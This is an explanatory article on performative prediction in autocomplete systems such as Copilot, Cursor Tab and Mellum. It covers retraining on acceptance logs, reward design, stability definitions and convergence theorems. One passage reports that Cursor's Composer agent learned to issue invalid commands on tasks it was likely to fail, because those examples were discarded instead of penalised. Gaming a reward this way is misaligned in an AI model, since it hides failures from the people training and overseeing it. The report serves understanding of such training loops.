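# Performative stability of autocomplete models retrained on the acceptances they induce

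## How does an autocomplete model come to be trained on reactions to its own suggestions?

An autocomplete system suggests the next words, lines or edits while a person types. Phone keyboards and email programs do this for prose, and GitHub Copilot, Cursor and the JetBrains editors do it for code. A language model, called the suggestion model, writes the suggestions. An acceptance occurs when the user inserts a shown suggestion, usually by pressing Tab, and the acceptance rate is the fraction of shown suggestions that users accept. The company that runs the system can keep an acceptance log, which records each context, the suggestion shown there and what the user did in response. Some companies train the next version of the model on that log.

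Training on the log makes a model a partial cause of its own training data. People can only accept what the current model shows them, and someone who presses Tab may end up with a line they would not have typed unaided. Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies models whose deployment changes the later data they are applied to. Much of it concerns whether a model eventually settles when a company keeps retraining it on the data the previous version induced. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data it induces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. How well the theory describes a real product depends on what the product records and how its makers use those records.

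### One suggestion, from keystroke to log

Suppose a programmer is renaming a function's argument from `fish` to `food` and has typed `fo`. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, which describes the newest Copilot model. Paying users could get that model in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor by 1 December 2026, according to Visual Studio Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026).

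The editor first assembles the model's context. For Copilot, this is code the programmer viewed recently, the current file, a list of recent edits and the line under the cursor. The model then generates a reply, which here completes `food` and changes the old name in two later lines and in a related file. The model can also return nothing. Gong and colleagues deliberately train for this, with 45% of the examples in their supervised training set calling for no edit.

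Some systems use a display filter, a rule or second model that hides suggestions unlikely to be accepted. Parth Thakkar uncovered one in an early version of Copilot in 2022. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes it as a logistic regression (a simple formula that turns weighted features into a probability) that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Its 11 inputs included the programming language, the characters just before the cursor and the user's response to the previous suggestion. A user's reaction to one suggestion could therefore affect whether the next one appeared, without any retraining.

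A displayed suggestion usually appears as ghost text, which is dimmed text at the cursor that is not yet part of the file. The user can accept it, dismiss it explicitly, or ignore it by doing something else, and Gong and colleagues count these three outcomes separately. Users may also delete or rewrite what they have just accepted. Microsoft therefore measures retention, or how much accepted text is still there after a set time, by counting the accepted characters that the user has not reverted 30 seconds and 5 minutes later.

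A full log entry would therefore hold the context, the suggestion, the response and what later happened to the text. The log also depends on the editor around the model. In one Copilot experiment, the team kept the model fixed and only stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, and dismissals per user fell by 22.40%. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) describes a setting with low, medium and high positions that controls how often Copilot makes suggestions and how large they are. Users have had this setting since October 2026, so two people with the same model and the same code can now produce quite different logs.

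### Three things to do with the log

The most direct use is imitation. An engineer takes the contexts $x$ in which users accepted a suggestion, pairs each with the accepted text $y$ (or with whatever text the user retained), and trains the new model to make $y$ likely given $x$:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{\text{accepted}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The objective rewards resemblance to text that past users accepted. Because the older model wrote most of that text, the new one partly copies its predecessor. Rejected suggestions drop out of the sum, so nothing trains the model to avoid them, and the objective has no term for interruptions. GitHub met a general form of this limit while building its next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code as well as continuations of it. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through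 custom model training* (2025) reports that supervised examples can show a model what a good edit looks like but cannot explicitly teach it what makes an edit bad. Raw logs may also be poor training data. When Gong and colleagues used rules alone to pick training examples from recorded editing sessions, the selection did not improve training. The recorded outcomes were informative but did not guarantee that an example was coherent or worth copying, and the team added a language model to vet each one.

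Developers can also use the log to train a separate classifier that estimates how likely a user is to accept a given suggestion in a given context. The system then hides suggestions whose estimated probability falls below a cut-off. This changes which suggestions users see, but not what the suggestion model generates. The old Copilot filter probably worked this way, though Jackson and colleagues can only guess that it predicted acceptance.

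The log can also supply a reward. In reinforcement learning a model tries out actions, receives a number for each, and shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. If an acceptance earns a positive number, training optimises the users' behaviour itself:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the suggestion model, treated as choosing actions, and $R$ is the reward. Showing nothing is also an action. This objective makes acceptance itself the goal, whereas imitation treats it as evidence that some text was good. Training can therefore increase acceptances by changing what the model suggests, when it shows suggestions, or both.

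### Cursor Tab

The fullest public description of a training loop that rewards accepted suggestions comes from Cursor, whose editor has a suggestion model called Tab. The model runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and in 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor wanted a high acceptance rate because wrong suggestions distract people. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor considered adding a filter like Copilot's, but preferred to change the model so that it would not produce bad suggestions.

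They illustrate the reward with simple numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth +0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so a model that maximises reward shows the former and withholds the latter. The same arithmetic gives any other threshold $t$: pay $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection. Nobody has to build an explicit estimate of $p$, although the model presumably forms something like one internally. The production reward is more complicated, since it also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

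To raise the expected reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. In plain words, the model chooses with some randomness, the users react, and the training step makes each choice more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, by an amount proportional to the reward. The mathematical basis is the policy gradient theorem, which for a single decision reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

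The left side is the direction in parameter space that raises the average reward fastest. The right side is an average over contexts, the suggestions shown there, whether users accepted them, and how the model's probabilities respond to a small change in its parameters. Cursor can observe or compute all of these, so it can estimate the direction without a formula for how users decide.

The averaged samples have to come from the model that the step is about to update. Such data, called on-policy data, are out of date after a single update, because the log then contains reactions to the previous model. Cursor therefore deploys each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users and collects reactions to it before taking the next step. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so 12 to 16 rounds fit in a day. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice of training on static datasets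 or paid labellers' work and releasing a new model every few months. The resulting model became Cursor's default, with fewer suggestions than its predecessor and a higher acceptance rate.

In this one-step form, the update credits a suggestion only with the reaction to that suggestion. If Tab also changes what people write an hour later, or makes them more likely to press the key, that change reaches the model through later batches of data, as a shift that the gradient did not account for.

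Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, its coding agent, which performs whole tasks on request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report new checkpoints as often as every five hours. One of their mishaps is relevant to any acceptance log because it shows that the examples a company leaves out also affect what the model learns. Composer sometimes has to issue commands to other software, and the pipeline originally discarded every example with an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

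### GitHub's data policy of April 2026

In *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* (2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train its models on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The data include outputs that users accepted or modified, inputs sent to Copilot, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The programme excludes Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and repositories that enterprises own.

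Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, users license their inputs and outputs to GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, for training unless they opt out. Opting out stops collection from that point on. GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but code that Copilot processes while someone works in a private repository counts as interaction data. The opt-out rule also applies to the individual Max plan, according to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*.

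GitHub supports the change by citing an earlier trial. Over the preceding year it had begun training on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and it says that acceptance rates rose in multiple languages as a result. This is plausible, but GitHub gave no figures and did not describe the comparison, and the acceptance rate is the measure that training on accepted outputs should raise first. GitHub also did not commit to imitation, filtering or reward in the announcements. They do establish that the data for a closed loop is available, at least from individual users who leave the setting unchanged.

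### Products that leave the loop open, or half open

A company can build a competitive suggestion model without training on acceptances. JetBrains, which makes programming editors, did so with Mellum (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025). It trained the model on about 4 trillion tokens (word fragments) of mostly public, permissively licensed code, then on realistic gaps cut out of such code. For the last stage, it sampled several completions of the same gap, had another language model score them, and applied direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better completion in a pair relative to the worse one. JetBrains used acceptances only afterwards, to test the model. Production versions of Mellum had an acceptance rate of 0.34 in Python, against 0.26 for the company's much smaller local model. *Mellum* mentions adding user data to the preference stage as a possible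 future step.

GitHub first trained the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions on programmers' edits, not on their reactions to a deployed model. It started with internal pull requests, the finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model was too cautious and did worse than an off-the-shelf one. Pull requests show the final code but not the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts or the moments when it was right to change nothing. GitHub therefore recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers and trained on those. It later added synthetic data from larger models, and reinforcement learning in which a large reasoning model graded each suggestion against written criteria.

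The unified Copilot model of 2026 keeps the grader and is an example of a partly closed loop. Like Cursor's model, it is trained with a policy gradient. For each stored editing context, the current model makes eight attempts, and the grader, which combines fixed rules with a language model, marks each one pass or fail. The attempts are therefore on-policy, but no user has to see them, and acceptance is not directly rewarded.

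User reactions also influence the model in other ways. To calibrate the grader, Gong and colleagues compared its verdicts with records of suggestions that users had accepted or rejected, and had a software agent revise the grader's instructions over 24 rounds. The same records form an offline benchmark that helps the team choose between checkpoints. Earlier models also affect the training examples. The team used its strongest checkpoint to extend single edits into sequences, and Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reports that some of the ghost text examples came from the previous completion model and were filtered for quality by a language model.

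User reactions also shape models through live trials. Microsoft gave 24 candidate models to randomly chosen users, mostly for a week or longer at a time, and compared each with the model then in service on accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions, retained characters and several other measures. It did not ship candidates that lost too many acceptances or too much retained text. Choosing models this way plays the same role as gradient updates at Cursor, but people make the decisions, and the steps are far fewer and much further apart.

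## What do "stable" and "optimal" mean for a model that changes its own data?

Most machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, so that future examples will resemble past ones whichever model is in use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction* and let the data depend on the model. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. "I apologise" is a performative utterance because saying it carries out the act it names.

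The problem is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tell this history in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named one form of the effect the self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, countered Morgenstern by proving that a published prediction can still come true. If predictions and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the published prediction, then a graph of outcome against prediction must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal. Some later critics thought real social responses were too abrupt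 for the continuity assumption, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023). The 1954 proofs also gave no efficient way to find such a prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives one that works even when the response is discontinuous.

### The definitions

Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $z$ one example from the log, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ the loss, which is higher when the model does worse on that example. For imitation, the loss is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the text a user accepted in context $x$.

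The distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ takes a model and returns the distribution of data that people produce while using it. If a company releases model $\theta$, its next log is a sample from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it induces itself:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The decoupled risk separates the model that people used from the model under evaluation:

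$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta')]$$

An engineer who tests a new candidate $\theta'$ on last month's log is estimating decoupled risk, because last month's users were reacting to the old model $\theta$. Retraining picks the candidate with the lowest decoupled risk, releases it, collects a new log and repeats. A performatively stable model $\theta_{PS}$ is one that this procedure returns unchanged, while a performatively optimal model $\theta_{PO}$ has the lowest performative risk of all:

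$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{PS},\theta') \qquad\qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathrm{PR}(\theta)$$

The first formula measures how well each model fits text that people wrote with $\theta_{PS}$, while the second measures how well each model fits the text that people would write with that same model. A company can therefore check stability by retraining on the log it already has and seeing whether the model changes. To check optimality, it would have to know how people would behave with every other model, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data gathered with a stable model never give a reason to replace it, even when a better model exists.

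### Two ways to sign an email

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same arithmetic can describe a choice between two phrasings. Suppose people end their emails with either "Kind regards" ($Y=1$) or "Thanks" ($Y=0$), and let $X=+1$ for a message to an outsider and $X=-1$ for one to a colleague. The model gives "Kind regards" a probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and people actually choose it with probability

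$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

Here $\mu$ is the writers' own leaning and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the model's influence. If $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 70% of messages to outsiders end in "Kind regards" when the model is neutral ($\theta=0$). If the model leans towards that phrase, writers use it slightly more often.

With squared error as the loss, the decoupled risk works out as

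$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = \tfrac14 - 2(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)\,\theta' + \theta'^2$$

Retraining holds $\theta$ fixed and minimises over $\theta'$, which gives $\theta' = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged ($\theta' = \theta$), so $\theta_{PS} = \mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. Setting $\theta' = \theta$ before minimising makes the data move with the model and gives the optimal model, $\theta_{PO} = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon) \approx 0.333$. Ordinary training on emails written with the neutral model gives $\theta = \mu = 0.2$.

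| Model | $\theta$ | Model's probability of "Kind regards" to outsiders | Share who write it | Loss from the model's error | Loss from writers' unpredictability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.183 |

The stable model's probabilities are exactly right. The optimal model overstates how often people write "Kind regards", yet it has a lower loss because the overstatement pushes writers towards the more common choice and makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss by fitting the existing data "learning" and lowering it by changing the data "steering". Replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the loss on the existing data by about 0.0069, but the resulting change in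 what people write lowers it by about 0.0111. The loss does not measure whether writers are happier with their emails.

Retraining would move the model away from the optimum. People using the optimal model write "Kind regards" to outsiders 76.7% of the time, so the next fit has $\theta = 0.267$, and further rounds bring $\theta$ back towards 0.25.

In this example the model's influence is self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts this with self-negating loops, in which people's reactions make the predicted outcome less likely. Writers might, for instance, avoid a phrase because software offers it to everyone. In such a loop with $\varepsilon = -0.2$, the stable value falls to 0.167 and the optimal value to 0.143, both below the writers' own leaning.

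More generally, the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ of a distribution map is the smallest number for which

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2$$

holds for every pair of models. The left side is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if probability were a pile of soil. In the email example this sensitivity is the size of the $\varepsilon$ in the formula. If it is zero, the data never move and all three solutions coincide. Whether retraining settles depends on how this number compares with the shape of the loss.

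A real log is a finite sample, so even a stable model will shift a little when retrained. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) divide the error after each round into new sampling error and error inherited from the previous model, which influenced the data. In the email example, a fifth of the old error carries over, which raises the long-run variance of $\theta$ by only about 4% over that of a single round. In a loop of the same form with $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the long-run variance would be almost 2.8 times that of a single round. Gao and colleagues also tested a system that chooses which language model should answer each query and learns from data that those choices helped produce. In this and their other experiments, standard confidence regions could miss the stable point much more often than their stated error rate.

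### What changes when the suggestion model changes

For autocomplete, the distribution map has to cover at least three kinds of behaviour: which contexts people reach, what they write there, and whether they accept a suggestion. Here $d_\theta(x)$ is how often context $x$ arises under model $\theta$, and $a_\theta(x,y)$ is the chance that a user accepts suggestion $y$ in that context. All three behaviours can change at once. An accepted line becomes part of the context for the next suggestion within seconds. Over months, a programmer may start using a library that the model often proposes, or learn to press Tab after less reading.

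Much of the theory covers a simpler case called outcome performativity, in which predictions change outcomes but not inputs. Perdomo has in mind settings such as health, where a prediction of heart disease may change a patient's future but not their smoking history. Autocomplete does not fit this case well, because its outputs become its inputs. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) notes a similar difficulty with recommender systems, which change both who uses a platform and how those people behave on it.

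In the basic map, the data also depend only on the current model, so the same model always induces the same data. Real users bring habits from older versions, so $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is easiest to interpret as how people would behave once they had adjusted to $\theta$.

### Imitation and filtering

Training on accepted text fits the definitions directly. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the imitation loss reproduces the distribution of text in the training set, context by context. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses this fact to show that changes in how often contexts arise do not alter the result, provided every context still appears. (A model of limited capacity would have to favour common contexts over rare ones.) If the training set contains only accepted suggestions, the next model is

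$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y\mid x)\,a_t(x,y)$$

where $a_t$ is the acceptance probability under model $t$. Suppose a model offers "Kind regards" and "Thanks" equally often, and users accept them 40% and 20% of the time. The accepted examples are then two-thirds "Kind regards". If users keep accepting at the same rates, the model after next offers it 80% of the time.

A model is stable in this loop when all the suggestions it makes in a given context are equally likely to be accepted. A model that only offers "Thanks" meets this condition trivially. It also predicts its own accepted text perfectly, so its loss is zero and it counts as performatively optimal, even if most people would have preferred "Kind regards". Both terms are defined relative to the chosen loss, and the imitation loss doesn't account for suggestions the model never made.

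Adding text that people typed without help can change which model is stable. Hardt analyses training sets in which a fraction $\lambda$ of the text comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed distribution $P^*$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the only stable model is $P^*$ itself. For autocomplete, the stable model would therefore reproduce unaided writing, as long as the typed text is independent of the model. In the email example, the stable model exaggerates the writers' leaning because the model's influence is added to their preference instead of replacing part of it, as it does in the mixture. Weak influence alone therefore does not guarantee that a stable model reflects how people would write without it.

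A display filter's objective includes acceptances and rejections, but only of the suggestions the filter lets through. It excludes the text's value to the user and how people would have responded to hidden suggestions. Changing the filter changes which suggestions appear in the next log, and it may also change $a_\theta$, for instance if users read more carefully once poor suggestions become rare. Hardt's result about shifting frequencies is of little help here, because it requires every case to remain in the data and a filter removes some of them.

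A stable filter whose probabilities match the observed acceptance rates may still be a poor one. Perdomo proves that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still have the highest performative risk of any predictor in its class. In the extreme case where people's chance of accepting always equalled the probability the model gave, every forecast would be calibrated. A constant forecast of 50% would then have a squared error of 0.25, while a constant forecast of 0% or 100% would make the outcome certain and the error zero.

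### Rewarding acceptance

When acceptance earns a reward, the goal is to maximise an average reward instead of minimising a loss. Let $r_\theta(x,y)$ be the average reward for showing $y$ in context $x$, given how people behave under model $\theta$. With Cursor's illustrative payoffs, $r_\theta = a_\theta - 0.25$. The performative value, which is the counterpart of performative risk, is

$$V(\theta) = \sum_x d_\theta(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r_\theta(x,y)$$

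The parameters appear in three places, so the product rule gives a gradient with three parts:

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}[\,r_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,] + \mathbb{E}[\,\nabla r_\theta(x,y)\,] + \mathbb{E}[\,r_\theta\nabla\log d_\theta(x)\,]$$

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which Cursor's method estimates. It already counts the immediate reaction to each suggestion, but it leaves out the other two parts. The second part covers changes in how people respond to the same suggestion, such as a growing readiness to press Tab, and the third covers changes in the contexts they reach. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for sequences of decisions, with extra terms for shifts in rewards and in how one situation leads to the next.

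A two-action example from Mandal and colleagues, relabelled here for autocomplete, shows how the omission can lower the acceptance rate. A model shows long suggestions a fraction $\theta$ of the time and short ones otherwise. Users accept long suggestions with probability $0.5 - 0.2\theta$ and short ones with probability $0.5 + 0.2\theta$, perhaps because a run of long suggestions makes a short one welcome. Short suggestions do better whenever the model shows any long ones, so the ordinary gradient ($-0.4\theta$) moves the model towards showing only short ones. That policy is stable and has a 50% acceptance rate. Including the effect on users' behaviour changes the gradient to $0.2 - 0.8\theta$, which is zero at the optimal policy, $\theta = 0.25$, where the acceptance rate is 52.5%.

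According to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026), a policy is locally stable if the ordinary gradient offers no further improvement. This means that, to first order, no small change to the policy would increase reward in the environment the policy has produced. The comparison holds that environment fixed, ignoring how another policy would change it. If each suggestion is a separate decision and the model can adjust its choice in every context independently, local stability is the same as full performative stability. When one suggestion affects which situations come next, a locally stable policy can earn less reward than a very different policy would in the same environment.

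Basu and colleagues tested a method that includes the missing terms. They used a simulated grid where a second agent could override the first one's moves. After 1,000 rounds the method reached a value of about 18, against about 5 for the better of two methods designed to find stable policies. But it relies on a formula for how the environment responds to the policy, and nobody has such a formula for people using autocomplete.

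Even the immediate reaction to a suggestion depends on how the software defines acceptance and rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a loop built on the coding plugin Continue. The plugin reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass. It therefore reports a rejection when a programmer finds a suggestion useful but types it out by hand.

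For the unified Copilot model, whose reward comes from a grader, $r$ stays fixed during training while the model changes. Microsoft's live trials come closer to measuring performative value, because users in each trial react to the candidate itself. An offline benchmark built from earlier users' acceptances cannot do this, because it tests every candidate on reactions to older models. But a live trial of a week or so will largely miss changes in users' habits that take months to form.

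## When does retraining settle at a fixed point?

In the email example, each round of retraining leaves a fifth of the previous model's error, so the model soon settles. That fraction depends on how much people's writing changes when the model changes, and on how much the best-fitting model changes when the writing does. Perdomo and colleagues combined the two in a convergence theorem published in 2020. Much of the later work on retraining is an attempt to relax the theorem's conditions.

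### The 2020 theorem

The theorem uses the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ and two properties of the loss. A loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient, meaning its slope as the parameters vary, changes by at most $L$ times any change in the example or in the parameters. It is $\gamma$-strongly convex if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Write $G(\theta)$ for the model that retraining returns after people have used $\theta$. Then for any two models

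$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below $\gamma/L$, the factor on the right is below 1. Retraining then converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least this factor in each round. In the email example, $L$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the factor equals $\varepsilon$, which is 0.2.

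The proof compares two starting models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they induce differ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ in earth mover's distance. Because the loss is smooth, swapping one dataset for the other changes the gradient of the average loss by at most $\varepsilon L\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ at any fixed parameter value. At $G(\theta')$, the gradient on the data from $\theta'$ is zero, since $G(\theta')$ is the best fit to that data (ignoring any limits on the parameters), so the gradient on the data from $\theta$ has norm at most $\varepsilon L\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. By strong convexity, that norm is also at least $\gamma$ times the distance from $G(\theta')$ to $G(\theta)$, the minimum on the data from $\theta$. Hence $\gamma\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert \le \varepsilon L\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$, which is the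 inequality above. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that always brings points closer by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map leads to it.

Retraining removes 99% of the initial error in seven rounds if the factor is 0.5, but takes 44 rounds if it is 0.9, which is 11 years for a company that releases a model every three months. Better analysis cannot prove faster convergence in general, because *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem that meets the theorem's conditions and on which retraining converges no faster than the theorem guarantees.

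### Loops that never settle

Some retraining loops have no stable model. Suppose an editor shows a phrase whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 50%, and writers always avoid the phrase when they see it suggested and always use it otherwise. If the model predicts 100%, the editor shows the phrase, nobody writes it, and the next model predicts 0%. The editor then hides the phrase, everyone writes it, and the prediction returns to 100%. This is an autocomplete version of a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues. Even with a weaker reaction, where 45% of writers use the phrase when they see it and 55% when they do not, retraining alternates between those two predictions forever.

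The theorem excludes such cases because a cut-off makes the distribution map discontinuous, so a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in behaviour. Cut-offs are common in practice, and early Copilot's 15% display filter is one example. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, which intervene when a student's predicted score falls below a cut-off. The likelihood of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

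Retraining can also fail to reach a stable model that exists. Perdomo and colleagues use the linear loss $L y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and an outcome $y$ that always equals $\varepsilon\theta$. The model $\theta=0$ is stable. But if the current $\theta$ is positive, the best fit to its data is −1, and if it is negative, the best fit is 1. From any start except zero, retraining jumps between −1 and 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. This happens because the loss has no curvature, so even a tiny shift in the data can move the best fit to an end of the range. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail if the loss is not smooth, or if $\varepsilon$ reaches $\gamma/L$.

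Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just past the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model by any method, not only retraining, is PPAD-hard. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. How far past the threshold the problem becomes hard depends on the precision required. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and an affine response (a constant plus a linear function of the parameters). Their hard cases confine the parameters to a bounded region. Without that restriction, the stable point in this setting is the solution to a system of linear equations.

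Perdomo and colleagues also studied repeated gradient descent, which takes one gradient step on the current model's data, deploys the result and repeats, as Cursor does with its reward. Their proof that it converges to the same stable model requires a sensitivity below $\gamma/(L+\gamma)$, even for very small steps. In the email example this limit is one half, although gradient steps there settle for any influence below 1. With large enough finite logs, both methods reach a small region around the stable model and stay there. The log size their bound requires grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each example. For 100 measurements, halving the region's radius multiplies the required log size by about $10^{30}$.

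### Neural networks and old datasets

Language models do not meet the theorem's conditions. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. Distance between parameters is also a poor guide to how differently people will behave, because two networks can have very different parameters and produce identical text, as happens when the units in a layer are reordered. And if the editor always shows the most probable completion, a tiny change in the parameters can replace one suggestion with another. The curvature condition fails even for much simpler models. Farina and Perdomo point out that in a linear model, neither squared loss nor log loss is strongly convex for every example unless the engineer adds a penalty.

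Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, moved the conditions from the parameters to the predictions. They reasoned that people react to what a model predicts, whichever parameters produced it. The loss now has to be strongly convex in the prediction, as squared error is for any network, and its slope with respect to the prediction must not exceed some number $M$. They measure changes in the data by the chi-squared divergence, which adds up the squared changes in how often each example occurs, each divided by the original frequency. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest divergence per squared unit of change in the predictions, retraining multiplies the distance between predictions by at most

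$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma}$$

where $C$ reflects how much rarer deployment can make any kind of input. This result assumes that the average of any two available prediction functions is also available. Networks of a fixed size do not satisfy that, but if they can approximate the ideal predictions to within a small error, retraining with squared loss still reaches a neighbourhood of the stable predictions whose size is proportional to that error. The factor has to be below one half in this case.

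One test of this used a simulated lender with a two-layer network and real credit data. Rejected applicants replaced their easily altered details, such as the number of open credit lines, with those of another applicant chosen at random. When every applicant had at least a 90% chance of rejection, the model's score had little effect on what applicants did, and retraining converged. It also converged when the minimum chance of rejection was 70%. The theory doesn't guarantee convergence when the minimum is below about 67%, where the score has more influence.

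These conditions are still hard to meet for text. The chi-squared divergence is infinite if a new model leads people to write something that never occurred before. And although log loss is convex in a language model's scores, it is very flat in some directions. With $K$ possible tokens, its curvature in the flattest direction is at most $1/K$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\gamma$ therefore cannot exceed 0.00002, so the theorem applies only if the model has almost no influence on users.

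Khorsandi and colleagues instead reused old logs. They proved that training on an even mixture of the last two datasets can settle with a contraction factor of up to $2/\sqrt3$, or about 1.155, where ordinary retraining needs a factor below 1. This result requires the initial and later data to weight inputs nearly the same way. In their lending simulation, adding the previous dataset nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment in the early rounds, and longer histories helped progressively less. They also proved that, under the 2020 conditions, no weighting of past datasets can reduce the worst-case factor to less than half of $\varepsilon L/\gamma$.

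### Choosing among models at random

Farina and Perdomo need no conditions on users because they don't require a single stable model. Suppose a company keeps a sequence of models and picks one at random for each prediction. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture induced. Microsoft's live trials of candidate models already use the infrastructure such a mixture would need.

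The regret of a sequence of models is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, whatever the data. Farina and Perdomo prove that an even mixture of the $T$ models such an algorithm produces is stable to within its regret divided by $T$, on average over the random data. This holds however abruptly users react to a suggestion, because no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data it will face.

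Gradient descent with suitable step sizes has no regret when the loss is convex. Retraining on all the data gathered so far has none when the loss is strongly convex. In the example of the phrase that writers avoid, the company could start with a model that shows the phrase and then train on every past outcome instead of only the latest. The predictions would run 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 50%, which is also the performatively optimal value. Behaviour would not settle, because the phrase would still appear after one release and vanish after the next.

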